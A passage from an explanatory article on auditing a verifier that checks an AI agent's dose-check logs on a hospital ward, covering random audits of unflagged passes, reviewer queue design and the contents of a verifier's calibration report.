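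Neither method finds omissions that the verifier scores as harmless, so the ward also needs to read some passes at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the benefit of also reviewing unflagged cases when checking US food-assistance payments. When the share of detectable errors that the AI caught dropped from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reached their error target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also reviewed unflagged ones.

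If the 10,000 runs are a month's work, auditing 25 random passes a month gives 300 a year, enough for the 1% bound given earlier. Because of the low-prevalence effect, it may help to mix these passes in with the alarms. If the queue held 130 strict alarms and 25 random passes, in random order and without the verifier's verdicts, about half the runs in it would contain an omission, so the auditor would have no reason to expect the next one to be fine. Planting a few omissions in the same queue would show how many the auditor misses.

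### What a verifier's report should contain

A ward considering buying a verifier needs enough information to redo these calculations with its own base rate and staff. Published results often don't provide it. Caruso and colleagues identified roughly 140 eligible comparisons but could use fewer than half, because the others did not report enough data to distinguish a change in threshold from a change in the ability to detect targets. A sufficient report can be short, as in this example for the ward's verifier, with invented test counts and 95% intervals.

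| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% (95 of 100 known omissions; 89% to 98%) |
| False-alarm rate | 5% (100 of 2,000 performed checks; 4.1% to 6.0%) |
| Base rate | 1% (20 of 2,000 randomly chosen due checks; 0.6% to 1.5%) |
| Threshold | alarm at a score above 0.40, chosen before the test |
| Unit | one due dose check; cancelled infusions excluded and counted separately |
| Calibration | 1 September 2026, with the versions of the agent, verifier and log format |

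With all three rates at their least favourable limits, about 9% of alarms would be real, and a nurse would spend roughly 45 minutes per real omission. At the most favourable limits, about 27% would be real, and the time would fall to roughly 15 minutes. The report should also state where the 100 known omissions came from, because a verifier that catches deleted calls may still miss outdated doses.

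The ward should measure the error rates again if the agent, its prompt, the log format or the pump's rules have changed since the calibration date.
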